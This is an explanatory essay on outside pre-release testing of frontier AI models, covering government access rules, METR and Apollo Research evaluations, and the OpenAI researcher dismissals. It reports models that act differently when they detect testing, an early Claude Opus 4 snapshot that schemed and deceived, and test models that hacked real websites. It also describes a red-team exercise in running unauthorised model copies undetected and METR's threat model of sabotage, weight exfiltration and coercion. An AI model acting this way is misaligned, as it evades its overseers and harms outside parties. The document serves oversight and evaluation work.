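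A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the arrangement and concludes that it works like a licensing system.

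Thirty days of access before release is enough for automated tests and some expert work, but it would start well after the first risks appear. For Mythos Preview, it would have started on March 8, when staff had already been using the model for 12 days. It is also hard to judge how the government uses the time. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

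| Rule | During training | During internal use | Around release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (version 3.4) | No fixed test point in the reporting rules | Analysis within 30 days of finding significantly higher risk | Analysis of significantly more capable models | Company policy |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards at the Critical level | Covers some significant agents | Safeguards at the High level | Company policy |
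| Google DeepMind's framework | No fixed compute interval | Safety case for some large-scale uses | Safety case at certain capability levels | Company policy |
| EU AI Act and Code | Notification, and light tests at points the developer chooses | Light tests at points the developer chooses | Full assessment | Act in force, Code voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | No specified test | Regular risk summaries to the state | Published report | In force |
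| US executive order | None | Government access in the last 30 days | None specified | Voluntary |

### What outside testers have received

Outside testers have no legal right of access, so they negotiate terms with each company. They usually get a model shortly before release. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025 and about four weeks with GPT-5 that summer. The British and American government institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases in 2024. Anthropic gave several outside groups, including government organisations, access to Mythos Preview to test for cyber, weapons, manipulation and loss-of-control risks.

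A few weeks of access before release may not be enough to evaluate a model that detects when it is being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, received early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release in February 2026. The model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo decided it could learn little about the model's alignment without long further experiments. There was too little time to run these before release, and Apollo gave no formal assessment.

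METR got a much broader view in 2026. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their agents. In a podcast episode about the project, Wiblin (2026) describes a METR tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic. The tester had to imagine being a malicious Claude and work out how to run unauthorised copies there without getting caught.

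This kind of exercise can find weaknesses that testing the model alone would miss, because a model's chance of misbehaving undetected depends on who reviews its code, what the monitoring covers and which credentials it can reach. An outsider with only an interface to the model can't see any of that. Three weeks is still a short time in a company whose models and security keep changing, and a human tester may overlook routes that a model would find.

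METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR used in its public report. That condition probably made the project possible, but it also means readers can't tell how much damaging evidence stayed private.

Outside reviewers can also check a company's reasoning without running new tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. It based this mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because the model had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. METR could compare the conclusion with its own measurements of the length of tasks Claude models can complete. Such a comparison requires little access to unreleased models, but it can show when a conclusion depends on a few people's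 opinions.

Security problems can also interrupt access. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations because, according to Mowshowitz, models in an evaluation it had run had unintended internet access and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only in a later review, prompted by the events at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the safeguards it introduced after the pause. When a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, new software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

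### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers also rely on employees to explain a model's training, point out weak tests and pass on warnings. A dispute at OpenAI has raised the question of how freely staff may do this. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

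OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

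It is unclear from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified. A company can have good reasons to withhold details of its security or unreleased models, even from a trusted tester. But if staff don't know which conversations with an approved tester could get them fired, they are likely to share less than the rules allow, and the tester won't know what is missing.

California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act, but it doesn't list private testers such as METR among the protected recipients. Ordinary contact between a company's researchers and an outside evaluator therefore depends mainly on company policy and the agreement between the two organisations. A written agreement that names the permitted contacts and topics would protect both sides better than leaving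 each employee to guess what is allowed.

### The argument about danger before release

In January 2025, METR argued for earlier oversight in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It warned that an AI agent inside a company could sabotage research, copy its own parameters out of the company's control, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. Some of this could happen during training, and a test just before release would come too late to prevent it. METR compared AI development with research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security applies long before anyone uses the results.

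The comparison is weak because a laboratory usually knows which pathogen it is handling, whereas a developer may not know what a model can do until it has trained and tested it. Rules for AI would have to cover models that might be dangerous, based on their size, on forecasts or on earlier snapshots, and some precautions would turn out to be unnecessary.

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) focuses on companies that use their best models to speed up AI research. Each model could help build a stronger one while outsiders still see only older products. The company might lose control of its models or gain great power without anyone else noticing. Model 2 is a mild example of these conditions, since its developer used it heavily and had no plan to release it. There is no public evidence that it led to either outcome.

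In 2025, this argument rested mostly on reasoning about future models. In 2026, unreleased models broke into outside systems and reached the internet during training, which confirmed the argument's central claim. These incidents did not show models pursuing power or long-term plans of their own. The case for security and monitoring during development is therefore much stronger, but the most extreme scenarios remain untested.

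Companies have several reasons to resist earlier outside testing, including commercial secrecy. Publishing an unreleased model's scores could show competitors that an approach works, which is a good argument against immediate publication but not against confidential testing. METR's project suggests that competing companies will give an outsider internal access if they have some control over what becomes public.

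The security objection is more serious, because every additional person with access to a model is another possible route for theft or misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few workers at Anthropic's data-labelling contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Having testers work on the company's premises and equipment reduces this risk but makes them more dependent on the company.

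Cost limits how many snapshots anyone can test thoroughly, but a developer can run cheap automated tests often and reserve expert trials for snapshots that show a clear jump in ability. The old compute triggers were meant to achieve roughly the same thing.

Finally, an early test may describe a version of the model that later training will change. In 2025, Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, which schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally. Anthropic traced part of the problem to training data it had left out by mistake, and reported that later training had largely fixed the behaviour. Apollo's scores therefore described the released model poorly. But they covered a version that staff could have started using, and they arrived while Anthropic could still change the training.
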